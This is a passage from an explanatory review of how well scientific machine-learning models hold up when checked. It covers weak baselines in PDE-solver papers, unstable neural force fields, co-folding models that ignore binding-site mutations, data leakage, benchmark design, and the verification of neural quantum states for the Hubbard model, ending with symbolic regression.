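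The ten papers were not a random sample. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, where conventional methods work best, so the result may not apply to something like a whole car. The baseline ratings were also their own judgements. They wrote to every paper's authors, received 15 replies, six of them in disagreement, and changed six of the 76 ratings. Even if many of the remaining judgements were wrong, weak baselines would still be common.

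Failures also tend to go unreported. Of 232 abstracts that gave experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Papers on physics-informed networks also suggest underreporting. Developers could see that these networks were slow, but only 5 of 60 papers on them compared speeds in the abstract, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win did so.

Even a fair speedup leaves out the cost of building the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use it before it saves any computing:

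N = (C_data + C_train) / [t (1 − 1/s)]

Here C_data and C_train are the computing times for the training data and the training, t is the time a conventional solver needs to match the network's accuracy, and s is the speedup at that accuracy. Suppose a team runs 400 training simulations that take 8,000 hours in total, and the training time and the network's own running time are negligible. If only a full 20-hour simulation is as accurate as the network, the network will have saved 8,000 hours after 400 uses. If a coarse one-hour simulation is just as accurate, saving that much time takes 8,000 uses.

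The 79% figure covers papers up to early 2023, and some signs suggest practice has improved since. In 2025, Jakeman and colleagues included comparison with alternatives among their 16 recommendations. Anwer and colleagues reported where their bracket network has no advantage over a direct solve. The recent weather studies compared networks with ECMWF's ensemble, which is a strong baseline. But these are individual examples, and a new count would be needed to show whether the typical paper has improved.

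### Accurate forces, broken simulations

Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeating this up to millions of times. Quantum calculations give accurate forces but are very slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. They have usually scored these networks by their average force error, although they run the simulations to learn things like how fast a liquid diffuses.

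Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested nine such networks by running simulations with them. For liquid water, they ran five simulations with each network, each lasting 500 picoseconds, or 500,000 steps. They counted a run as unstable once the pattern of spacing between atoms differed too much from that in the reference simulation. These are the results for four of the networks, each trained on 10,000 snapshots of water.

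| Network | Average force error (meV/Å) | Average stable time (of 500 ps) | Error in diffusion rate (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | runs too short to measure |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine networks, but its simulations collapsed after 25 picoseconds on average. DeepPot-SE's force error was eight times larger, yet its runs lasted about ten times as long and gave the most accurate diffusion rate. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since SphereNet's runs never collapsed but its diffusion rate was off by nearly 100%.

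In the force test, all the atoms' positions come from the reference simulation. When the network runs a simulation, its own forces decide where the atoms go next, so a small error can push them into an arrangement that was not in the training data. The network's error may be larger there, and it can predict enormous forces that make the simulation fail. Very rare errors are enough to start this. A run with 192 atoms and 500,000 steps needs 96 million forces, so if the network gets one force in a million badly wrong, the run will include about a hundred such errors, even though errors that rare would hardly change the average force error.

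More data reduced the force error but did not reliably fix the instability. GemNet-T and three other networks stayed unstable even with the largest training set, and shortening the time step didn't help GemNet-T. The network's design mattered more in a test on a small peptide. GemNet-T, which guarantees that energy is conserved by calculating forces as the slope of an energy, finished all six runs, while a close variant that predicts the forces directly finished none. In a solid battery material, most networks finished their runs, and those with lower force errors generally gave more accurate diffusion rates. Force error may be a better guide in a solid because the atoms move less and stay closer to arrangements in the training data.

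The networks tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones perform. But the test applies to any force model, and a chemist who needs a diffusion rate should ask how large the model's error in that rate is.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule, called a ligand, sits on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, which is roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold 3 is the best-known of these models. On PoseBusters, a common benchmark, 80.5% of its predictions are correct, or 93.2% if the user specifies the binding site, according to *On the generalization and usability of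 cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked what happens when the original answer should no longer be right. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the binding site help to hold it. The team changed all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, in three ways:

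- They replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that grip the ATP.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling, so that it fills the site.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid very different in size and polarity.

All four models tested, including AlphaFold 3, still favoured the original site. With phenylalanine in the way, some moved the ATP partly out, while two left it entirely inside. Atoms overlapped in several predictions. Three of the four models also kept the ligand in place on MEK1, a protein that was not in their training data. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. In each of the three tests, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in place.

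Masters and colleagues also ran long simulations of the ligand entering and leaving the site to check whether binding was physically possible. ATP occupied the unaltered site 61% of the time and the glycine version 42% of the time, but it never occupied the other two versions. The glycine test is weak evidence against the models because ATP can still bind there. The other two tests are much stronger evidence for CDK2. The team did not run these simulations for the 285 complexes and only assumed that the ligand should leave.

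A test on glucose shows why such a check is needed. The team added methyl groups to the sugar one at a time to weaken its hold on an enzyme. Chai-1, which was more sensitive to the changes than the other models, moved the glucose out of its binding site after the first methyl group. The paper describes this as the expected response. In the simulations, however, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1's greater sensitivity did not necessarily make it more accurate.

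In one of the main objections in the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out that developers built these models for proteins and ligands known to bind, so a failure to recognise non-binding pairs is perhaps unsurprising. Reviewers also argued that users could tell from low confidence scores when to distrust a prediction. Masters and colleagues answered with results from the 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly on the unaltered proteins, and between 42% and 52% were still in the same place after the alterations. These results answer much of the objection about confidence scores, although one reviewer had asked for a cutoff of 90.

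Another objection is that AlphaFold 3 also uses an alignment, a set of related protein sequences from a database, and changing a few amino acids barely changes which relatives the search finds. Masters and colleagues agree that this probably explains much of the behaviour. *AlphaInterp* supports this explanation by showing that, without the alignment, altering only 10% of the amino acids drastically changed AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes. But knowing the cause doesn't make the predictions right, and someone studying a mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug wants an answer for the mutant itself.

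Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 proteins with amino acid changes chosen to be as disruptive as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold with 40% of the amino acids changed. With 20% changed, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. Nobody had measured the structures of the altered proteins, so the study can't show how wrong the predictions were. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured changes in structure. AlphaFold 3 and a newer model, Boltz-2, predicted these changes with limited accuracy and did worst on the mutations that disturbed the protein most.

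### Leakage

A high score can also come from test cases that resemble the training data too closely. Leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into training, can happen even if no files are copied. Fu and colleagues drew their water snapshots at random from one simulation that recorded a snapshot every 10 femtoseconds. With their largest training set, almost every test snapshot was only 10 femtoseconds away from one of the 90,000 training snapshots, and the atoms barely move in that time. This may be one reason the force errors looked so good.

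Splitting data by date doesn't ensure that test structures differ much from the training data. Developers of co-folding models often train on structures published before 2021 and test on later ones. But Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, points out that researchers keep publishing structures nearly identical to old ones, and shows eight examples from PoseBusters. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the Runs N' Poses benchmark from 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff. They concluded that four leading models largely memorise ligand positions. In an earlier paper by the same group, which Walters discusses, success fell almost linearly as the test complexes became less similar to the training data.

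Comparison with a simple baseline can reveal the same problem. In a blind challenge on an antiviral target, several co-folding entries placed more than 80% of the ligands correctly. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that a later baseline, which fitted each new molecule onto the known position of a similar one, reached about 70%. Anyone who could look up a related structure could therefore have matched most of the co-folding entries' accuracy.

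The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 489 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program, which tries positions on a fixed protein structure and scores them with simplified physics. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully linked to how closely a ligand resembled one in the training data.

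These findings are compatible because the Mac1 test paired new ligands with a familiar protein. Before the models' training cutoffs, public databases held structures of up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules bound to Mac1. The Mac1 result applies to a drug project well under way, whereas the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses are more like the start of work on an unfamiliar target. According to Walters, developers of co-folding models tend to say that most drug discovery involves familiar proteins, while many others in the field say that most effort goes into new ones.

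### Splitting by geometry, material or operating regime

To prevent leakage, a team has to decide which cases are closely related and keep each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Suppose a team simulates 20 wing shapes at 15 angles each, for 300 cases. If it picks 30 test cases at random, nearly every one will come from a wing that the network has also trained on at neighbouring angles. The score then measures how well the network fills in missing angles. To find out how it handles a new wing, the team has to hold out all 15 angles for several wings. For cars, the error was 4% within one family and 73% or more outside it.

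With materials, the family held out for testing might be every specimen cut from the same plate or every alloy containing a certain element. For simulated atoms, it should be at least a whole simulation, and preferably a whole temperature or phase if the model will be used on new temperatures or phases. For example, a chemist could train on liquid water and test on ice.

Operating conditions such as speed, load and temperature usually vary continuously, so the team should hold out one end of the range for testing. Holding out the middle tests only interpolation, as with the aerofoil network at a Reynolds number of 4 million. The test set should also include cases in which more than one condition is new, because a network may work on a new wing at ordinary speeds and on a familiar wing at high speed, yet fail on a new wing at high speed.

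No train-test split is right for every purpose, and a strict one can understate how well a model will perform if it will only be used on familiar cases. Plotting the error against distance from the training data, as Škrinjar's group did, is therefore more useful than reporting one number. The distance measure has to cover everything that may change. Škrinjar's group compared the protein sequence, the binding site and the ligand, whereas comparing ligands alone would have missed cases where the protein was familiar. If the team has also written down its conditions for testing and for use, as Jakeman and colleagues recommend, a reader can see how much they differ.

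If developers keep choosing models by their test scores, those scores become inflated, even when the training and test data are perfectly split. Suppose a team tries 100 networks that are equally good, and chance shifts each one's test score with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest-scoring network will score about 2.5 points above its true accuracy. The team can avoid this by choosing the network on separate data and using the test set once.

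### The case for benchmarks

The critics also used benchmarks to make their case. McGreivy and Hakim could re-run other people's comparisons because the problems had public definitions and known answers. Fu and colleagues could test nine networks on the same simulations. Anyone with the model and the data can recompute a score and show that it was wrong, whereas an expert's opinion that a model "understands" chemistry is hard to test.

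Developers also use benchmarks as targets. Runs N' Poses was built to expose memorisation, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, says that its newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the benchmark's cases least like the training data. However, the system is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that scientists working on open tools can only guess how it gets its results. They also can't run the altered binding-site tests on it unless the company gives them access.

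Weather forecasting may be the best example of progress under shared tests. Everyone can check forecasts for the same days against the same records, conventional physics-based forecasts are a strong baseline, and each day brings new weather that no developer could have trained on. On these tests, neural networks caught up with physics-based forecasts and now beat them on many scores, though the withheld-storm experiment revealed a failure that ordinary scores had not.

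McGreivy and Hakim want funders to set up more challenges like CASP, the protein-folding competition that made AlphaFold well known. They say a good challenge problem should be unsolved or extremely tedious to solve by standard methods, its answers should be checkable, and scientists should agree that a solution would be valuable. Weak baselines are less of a danger when there is either a clear standard method to compare against or no existing method at all. CASP also tests predictions of structures that the organisers have not yet released, which makes leakage much harder.

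### Matching a benchmark to a use

A model can be good enough for one use and not for another. Besides the Mac1 test, Kim and colleagues tried to separate molecules that bind from those that don't, using more than 2,000 compounds that chemists had tested against three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence score ranked a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder 56%, 46% and 61% of the time on the three proteins, compared with 79%, 71% and 77% for the docking program. Guessing would give 50%. Docking had an advantage because it had been used to select the compounds. Still, a chemist who chose AlphaFold 3 to separate binders from non-binders because of its 70% on Mac1 would be relying on a score for a different task.

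A team that wants to use a benchmark as evidence should therefore start from the decision. Take a car designer who will use a surrogate to pick 20 shapes out of 200 for full simulation. Average pressure error is not quite the right quantity for this. What the designer needs to know is how often the best of the 200 shapes ends up among the 20. The benchmark for this use should contain:

- whole body types that the network has not trained on, if the next project will involve one, along with a measure of how different they are
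- the share of trials in which the best shape was lost, and how much drag that cost in the worst trial, rather than an average alone
- a strong rival, such as a coarse flow simulation with the same total computing budget, and a trivial one, such as ranking the shapes by frontal area
- a pass mark that the designer set before seeing the results
- wind-tunnel measurements for some of the shapes, if the claim is about real cars rather than simulated ones

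The number of test cases limits how strong a claim the benchmark can support. If a model fails in 1% of uses, its chance of passing all of 300 independent test cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the cases resemble those in use. In general, showing with the same confidence that the rate is below p takes about 3/p cases without a failure. That is practical for choosing car shapes, but a limit of one failure in a million uses would take three million cases, so a team that needs that level of safety has to find most of its evidence elsewhere.

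## Neural quantum states: what a low energy guarantees

For many problems in quantum physics, there is no known answer to benchmark a model against. Physicists can still compare the energies of two neural quantum states, because neither can fall below the true minimum and the lower one is therefore closer to it. They learn much less from this comparison about the networks' other predictions.

### An amplitude on request

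The Hubbard model is a simplified picture of electrons in a solid. The electrons sit on a square grid, where each site can be empty, hold one electron with spin up or down, or hold one of each. An electron can hop to a neighbouring site, and two electrons on the same site raise the energy by U. Physicists measure all energies in units of t, the strength of hopping. They study the model because it may explain why some copper oxides superconduct, or carry current without resistance, at unusually high temperatures.

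There are about 10³⁶ ways to place 28 electrons of each spin on an 8 × 8 grid of sites. The quantum state gives each configuration an amplitude, a number whose squared magnitude is proportional to the probability of finding the electrons arranged that way. The network takes a configuration as input and returns its amplitude. *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States* (Döschl and Bohrdt, 2026) points out that there is no guarantee that a network of practical size can represent the desired state, even approximately.

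Each training step has three parts. The program first samples configurations by making small random changes, such as moving one electron. It accepts any change that makes the configuration more probable, and accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new squared amplitude to the old one. The program needs only this ratio, so it never has to add up all 10³⁶ probabilities.

For each sampled configuration s, the program then calculates a local energy:

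E_loc(s) = Σ H(s, s′) ψ(s′)/ψ(s)

Here ψ is the network's amplitude and H(s, s′) is the entry of the energy matrix that links configurations s and s′. Most entries are zero, so in the Hubbard model the sum covers only s itself, which contributes U for every doubly occupied site, and the configurations one hop away. The average of the local energies is the estimated energy of the state.

Finally, the program adjusts the weights to lower that average, roughly by raising the amplitudes of configurations whose local energy is below average and lowering the others. Most teams use stochastic reconfiguration, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the quantum state rather than the weights. According to *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, a recent reformulation made the method practical for networks with up to a million weights, often with only about a thousand samples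 per step.

### A floor under the energy

Any state is a combination of states with definite energies E₀ ≤ E₁ ≤ E₂ and so on, where E₀ belongs to the ground state, the one physicists want. If pₖ is the share of the k-th state in the combination, the average energy is

E = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

Since the shares add up to 1, E cannot be less than E₀. This is the variational principle, and it holds for any network, however it was trained. The lower of two energies is therefore always closer to E₀, a guarantee that surrogates lack.

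However, the principle applies to the exact average, which the program can only estimate from samples. For the most accurate 8 × 8 network discussed below, the local energy varies between samples by about 0.016t per site. Estimating the average to within 0.00001t, the precision its developers report, takes about 2.5 million independent samples. With fewer, the estimate can fall below the true ground-state energy by chance.

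Sampling that gets stuck in one group of configurations is a worse problem, because the energy can then look excellent while the state is poor. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* recommends repeating the final measurement with new sampling runs from independent starting points. Some networks avoid the problem by generating each configuration from scratch, one site at a time. Readers also need to check whether a published energy is a direct average or an extrapolation to a larger calculation, because an extrapolated energy can lie below E₀.

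### Small energy errors and larger errors elsewhere

Even an exact average leaves a lot open, as a system with only two energy levels shows. Let the ground state have energy 0 and the excited state energy 1, so that the gap between them is 1. Suppose the network's state is

√(1 − p) × (ground state) + √p × (excited state)

The network's state has energy p, which is also its energy error. An observable, or measurable quantity, that swaps the two states has an average of zero in the true ground state but 2√(p(1 − p)) in the network's state. If the energy error is 0.0001, the error in this average is 0.02, two hundred times larger. Reducing the energy error a hundredfold reduces the error in the observable only tenfold.

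*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (Qi and Earls, 2026) shows a similar effect in trained networks, where changing one internal feature shifted an observable but barely changed the energy.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let Δ be the gap between the ground state and the next level. Every part of the network's state that isn't the ground state adds at least Δ times its share to the energy error. The infidelity I, the total share of these wrong parts, therefore satisfies

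I ≤ (E − E₀)/Δ

For an observable O, let ‖O‖ be the largest size of any value that a measurement of it can give. The error in its average has one part proportional to I, from the wrong states themselves, and another proportional to √I, from interference between the wrong states and the right one. Together they are never more than

2‖O‖√I

In the two-level example, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the limit is nearly reached.

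These limits soon become useless as the number of particles grows, because the total energy error grows with the size of the system and the gap usually does not. The best 8 × 8 network has an estimated error of 0.0034t per site, or 0.22t in total. If the gap were 0.5t, the infidelity could be as high as 0.44, and an observable with values between −1 and 1 could be off by as much as 1.3. On a grid of 1,024 sites, an error of only 0.001t per site adds up to about 1t, twice the assumed gap. The limit on infidelity is then above 1, which every state satisfies.

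The predictions can still be good. Ten thousand separate copies of the two-level system, each with an energy error of 0.0001, have a total energy error of 1 and a combined infidelity of 63%, yet a measurement on any one copy is wrong by at most 0.02. Real electrons interact, so their errors may not stay this small and separate, and physicists need other evidence that they do.

### The variance and a limit from below

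The spread of the local energies provides some of that evidence. If the network has found a state with a definite energy, every configuration gives the same local energy, and the variance is zero. The variance is

Var = ⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²

where the angle brackets mean an average over the state. But excited states have definite energies too. In the two-level example, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0, where the answer is right, and also at p = 1, where the energy is too high by the whole gap.

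Someone who knows where the next level lies can rule this out and get a lower limit on the ground-state energy. No level lies between E₀ and E₁, so (Eₖ − E₀)(Eₖ − E₁) is never negative for any level. Averaging this product over the network's state gives Var + (E − E₀)(E − E₁) ≥ 0. If E is below E₁, it follows that

E₀ ≥ E − Var/(E₁ − E)

This is Temple's bound. Together with the variational principle, it places the true energy between two computable numbers, provided that E₁ is known or has a lower bound that is still above E. For the two-level system, Temple's bound gives E₀ exactly.

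For the 8 × 8 network, the total variance is about 1.02t². With a gap of 0.5t, Temple's bound would allow an energy error of 0.057t per site, about 17 times the estimated error. The bound loosens for larger systems because the variance grows with the number of sites. It also requires the next energy level, which may be as hard to find as the ground state.

In practice, physicists usually extrapolate to zero variance. As a network improves, its energy tends to fall linearly with its variance, so they plot energy against variance and extend the line to zero variance. *Beyond Variational Bias* (Viteritti, Rende and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error of its 8 × 8 network this way. The method resembles Richardson extrapolation on a mesh, and it can fail in a similar way if the points do not yet lie on the final straight line, or if the line leads to the energy of an excited state instead of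 the ground state.

### The V-score

Comparing energies works only within one problem. Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, wanted a measure that would also show which problems are hard. Their paper, published in *Science* in 2024, defines

V-score = N × Var/(E − E∞)²

where N is the number of spins or particles and E∞ is the average energy of a completely random state. Subtracting E∞ stops the score from depending on where the energy scale starts, and the other factors make it independent of the units and, for most states of interest, of the system's size. A lower score is better.

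The team collected results for models of magnets, of electrons on grids (including the Hubbard model), and of single sites coupled to a surrounding metal. The methods included neural networks, older hand-designed wave functions, simulated quantum circuits and tensor networks, which store the state as linked small tables of numbers. Where exact energies were available, the V-score consistently predicted the order of magnitude of the relative energy error. The team ranked the problems by the V-score of the method that reached the lowest energy on each.

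| Problem | Typical best V-score |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional chains | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Magnets on a square grid without competing forces | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Two-dimensional Hubbard model | about 10⁻² |
| Magnets on kagome and pyrochlore lattices, built from triangles and tetrahedra | above 10⁻² |

For the last two groups, the team expected energies to be accurate to only one or two digits. Magnets on triangles are hard because neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions, and three spins in a triangle can't all point opposite to each other. Physicists call this frustration.

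A low V-score does not guarantee a small error, because an exact excited state scores zero however large its error is. Wu, Rossi and colleagues argue that a measure that is provably reliable in all cases is unlikely to exist, because it would let people solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Scores from different papers may also use different zero points for the energy. For particles that can share a site, *Accurate neural quantum states for interacting lattice bosons* (2024) replaces E∞ with the energy of a simple approximate theory.

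### What the networks have reached since

The V-score of Viteritti and colleagues' best 8 × 8 network is about 0.003, calculated from the energies and variances they report. In *Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States*, Rende, Viteritti and Georges (2026) report figures that give V-scores of about 0.006 on a 16 × 16 grid and 0.009 on a 24 × 24 grid with 504 electrons. These scores are better than the typical 2024 score but still far from the values for simple magnets. In *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,024 graphics processors to reach 32 × 32 sites. On their 16 × 16 grid, all their networks came within 0.002t per site, or 0.3%, of a separate estimate of the exact energy.

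Neural quantum states have also helped to settle a dispute about a frustrated magnet called the J₁–J₂ model, in which interactions push each spin on a square grid to point opposite to both its nearest and its diagonal neighbours. For years, different methods gave different phases when the diagonal interaction was about half as strong as the nearest-neighbour one. A combination of a small network and a conventional wave function, on grids of up to 18 × 18 sites, supported a sequence of phases that includes a spin liquid, in which the spins never settle into a fixed pattern. Later networks without the conventional part reached similar and then lower energies. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* describes the result as a consensus. It also cites a study in which the V-score fell roughly as a power of the computing used for training, but fell more slowly for more frustrated magnets.

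### Stripes or superconductivity?

No such consensus exists for the Hubbard model in the conditions most relevant to copper oxides: U = 8t, one electron missing for every eight sites, and some hopping along the diagonals. Striped and superconducting order compete there. In a striped state, the missing electrons gather along lines, and the magnetic pattern reverses across each line. In a superconducting state, electrons form pairs that remain correlated over long distances.

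*Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (2025) reported stripes, while *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) reported both superconductivity and stripes. Viteritti and colleagues suspected that the design of the networks caused the difference. To test this, they varied only the last stage of one network, which makes the amplitude change sign when two identical electrons swap places, as quantum mechanics requires. The simplest version of this stage, a determinant, can easily describe stripes but not pairs. A determinant in a transformed description, where missing electrons stand in for one kind of electron, favours pairs. A Pfaffian, a related formula, can describe both.

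After training on the 8 × 8 grid, the three energies differed by at most 0.002t per site, but the pairing order was about a quarter as strong with the plain determinant as with the transformed one. The team then imposed the grid's symmetries on each state, so that shifting or rotating all the electrons left the physics unchanged.

| Last stage | Energy per site before | Energy per site after | Pairing order after | Stripe order after |
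|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | −0.7451 | −0.7499 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Pfaffian | −0.7471 | −0.7506 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Transformed determinant | −0.7465 | −0.7503 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three states now had both stripes and pairing. The agreement is more qualitative than quantitative, because their pairing orders still differed by about 40%.

The team also tested a version of the model in which electrons on the same site attract each other, for which another method gives numerically exact results. The plain determinant's energy was only 0.55% too high, but it underestimated long-distance pairing by a factor of ten. Imposing the symmetry under shifts cut the energy error to 0.04% and brought the pairing close to the exact result. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that a state with an accurate energy can still have the wrong physics, because the right answer is known.

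Imposing symmetry afterwards takes too much computing on large grids, so Rende and colleagues built the symmetry under shifts into the network. On grids of up to 24 × 24 sites, their energies were lower than any published for purely striped states, and they found robust superconductivity. Two months later, Chen and colleagues reached still lower energies with other networks, but their best states had strong stripes and weak or no superconductivity. They regard the state found by Rende and colleagues as a real competing state, a nearly uniform superconductor with slightly higher energy than the ground state.

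Chen and colleagues found that, without diagonal hopping, the energy ranking of the two competing states depended on the grid size. At 16 × 16 sites, the superconducting state was lower by 0.0003t per site, while at 32 × 32 the striped state was lower by 0.0006t. Both differences are smaller than the error that may remain in the energies. If further training lowered one state by 0.001t and the other by 0.002t, the ranking could reverse again. The variational principle guarantees that the lower energy is closer to E₀, but not that the state with that energy is in the right phase.

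*Multi-reference variational states resolve stripe selection and local d-wave pairing* (Shang and Yang, 2026) added a third type of calculation in November. Its starting states contain no pairs, which removes one possible bias towards superconductivity. With diagonal hopping, pairs still formed along the stripes, but Shang and Yang detected no correlation between pairs on different stripes. The uncertainties are large enough to allow weak superconductivity. The case for stripes is fairly strong because they appear with quite different networks, but whether there is long-range superconductivity remains open.

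### When the state changes in time

Physicists also use neural quantum states to calculate what happens after a sudden change, such as switching on a magnetic field. The Schrödinger equation determines how the state must change at every moment, and the program looks for the change in the network's weights that comes closest to it, rather than minimising the energy. If the forces stay constant, the total energy should too, but this is a weak check because a network that never changed would also pass it.

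A better check is the residual, the part of the required change that the network cannot represent. Exact quantum evolution preserves the distance between two states, so old errors do not grow. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the residuals over time. With a residual of 0.01 per unit of time, the distance from the true state after 10 units is at most 0.1, and an observable with values between −1 and 1 is wrong by at most 0.2. As with the residual bounds for equation solvers, this limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the residual. It also leaves out errors from finite time steps, and for a given accuracy per particle the residual grows with the size of the system.

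Sampling can also miss part of the state's evolution, because the program never visits configurations whose amplitude is zero, even if the amplitude there is about to change. Such zeros often appear as a state evolves, so some newer methods take a short exact time step and then fit the network to the result.

Teams also repeat the calculation with more samples, larger networks and shorter steps, and compare it with tensor networks for as long as those remain accurate. Sometimes they can also test the results against theory. When a magnet passes through a phase transition at a finite speed, it breaks into domains, and the quantum Kibble–Zurek theory predicts how the leftover energy depends on the speed. Results from neural quantum states and tensor networks, with different conditions at the edges of the grid, fell on the same predicted curve. This agreement supports both methods for this quantity,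 but it is weaker evidence for other quantities.

### Verification and validation without an answer

ASME's distinction between verification and validation still applies to these networks. Verification means checking whether the network has found the ground state of the Hubbard model, and validation means checking whether the Hubbard model describes a real copper oxide.

For code verification, a team can run its program on small grids, where exact solutions are possible, or on special cases such as the attractive model. For solution verification, it can track the energy and variance as the network improves. This may be enough if the team only needs the energy. If it needs the strength of superconductivity, it should track that too, and repeat the calculation with networks whose designs favour different answers. Chen and colleagues recommend such cross-checks because they found that even very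 large networks keep biases that training does not remove.

The size of the grid needs a separate check because a real crystal has far more than 1,024 sites. Chen and colleagues extended their Pfaffian results to an infinite grid by fitting a straight line to the values for several sizes. The superconducting order was consistent with zero when they fitted three sizes, but was 0.010 ± 0.003 when they fitted only the two largest. The answer to the main question, whether there is superconductivity, therefore depends on which sizes go into the fit, however accurate each energy is.

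Measurements on copper oxides can't replace these checks. Neutron experiments on one such material, with one electron missing for every eight copper sites, show a magnetic pattern that repeats every eight sites. Shang and Yang's states have the same period. This agreement is encouraging, but the model leaves out much of the real material, so errors in the model and in its solution could cancel, as they did for the surrogate that matched the wind tunnel.

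Experiments with ultracold atoms offer a more direct test. Physicists can hold atoms in a grid of laser light so that they hop and repel each other almost exactly as in the Hubbard model. Although this is a physical measurement, it would mainly serve as verification, because it shows what the model's equations predict, not whether they describe a copper oxide. A fair comparison also has to account for temperature, because the networks describe the ground state and the atoms are always somewhat above absolute zero.

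## Looking inside trained physics models

Neural quantum states can have nearly the same energy but give different results for superconductivity, so some physicists have begun to examine the networks themselves. Modellers can either build a model that people can read or train an opaque one and analyse it afterwards. There are turbulence models of both kinds, including some from Sandia.

### Building in symmetry and short formulas

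Many industrial flow programs calculate only the average flow, because following every eddy takes too much computing. Averaging the equations leaves an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which represents the eddies' effect on the average flow. The program needs a formula for it, which engineers call a closure.

A plain network trained as a closure might give a different answer if the engineer merely turned the coordinate axes. A tensor-basis neural network avoids this by writing the part of the stress that depends on direction as

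b = g₁T₁ + g₂T₂ + g₃T₃ + …

Each T is a fixed combination of the local rates of stretching and rotation. The network calculates only the coefficients g, using quantities that don't depend on the axes. Rotating the axes therefore rotates every T with them and leaves every g unchanged. *Symmetry aware Reynolds Averaged Navier Stokes turbulence models with equivariant neural networks* (2025) points out that any kind of network can supply the coefficients without breaking the symmetry. The symmetry is guaranteed for all possible weights, but the network that calculates the coefficients is as hard to interpret as any other.

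Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026), in *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, replaced the network with polynomials. They worked on simulations that resolve the large eddies and need a closure only for the small ones. Their method multiplies a minimal set of tensors by polynomial terms of limited order and keeps only a few of the products. They wanted closures whose physics an engineer could read from the formula and that would take less computing than a network.

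### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits data or imitates a larger model. It usually goes like this:

1. The modeller chooses the variables and the permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and powers.
2. The program generates many candidate formulas and fits the constants in each.
3. It scores each formula on its error, with a penalty for length.
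4. It alters and recombines the best formulas, scores the new ones and repeats the process many times.
5. The modeller picks a formula that is both short and accurate, and tests it on data kept out of the search.

Sparse regression is a simpler version in which the modeller lists the possible terms in advance and the program sets most of their coefficients to zero.

Several formulas may fit the same data equally well. Suppose the maker of the bookshelf has measured planks between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long, and takes the sag of a 1-metre plank as the unit. The formulas L³ and 3L − 2 differ by at most 4% over that range, so measurements with a scatter of 5% cannot distinguish them. For a 2-metre shelf, however, the first gives 8 and the second 4. With a formula, the maker can see the problem, because 3L − 2 predicts an absurd negative sag for any plank shorter than 67 centimetres. A network fitted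 to the same planks might make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

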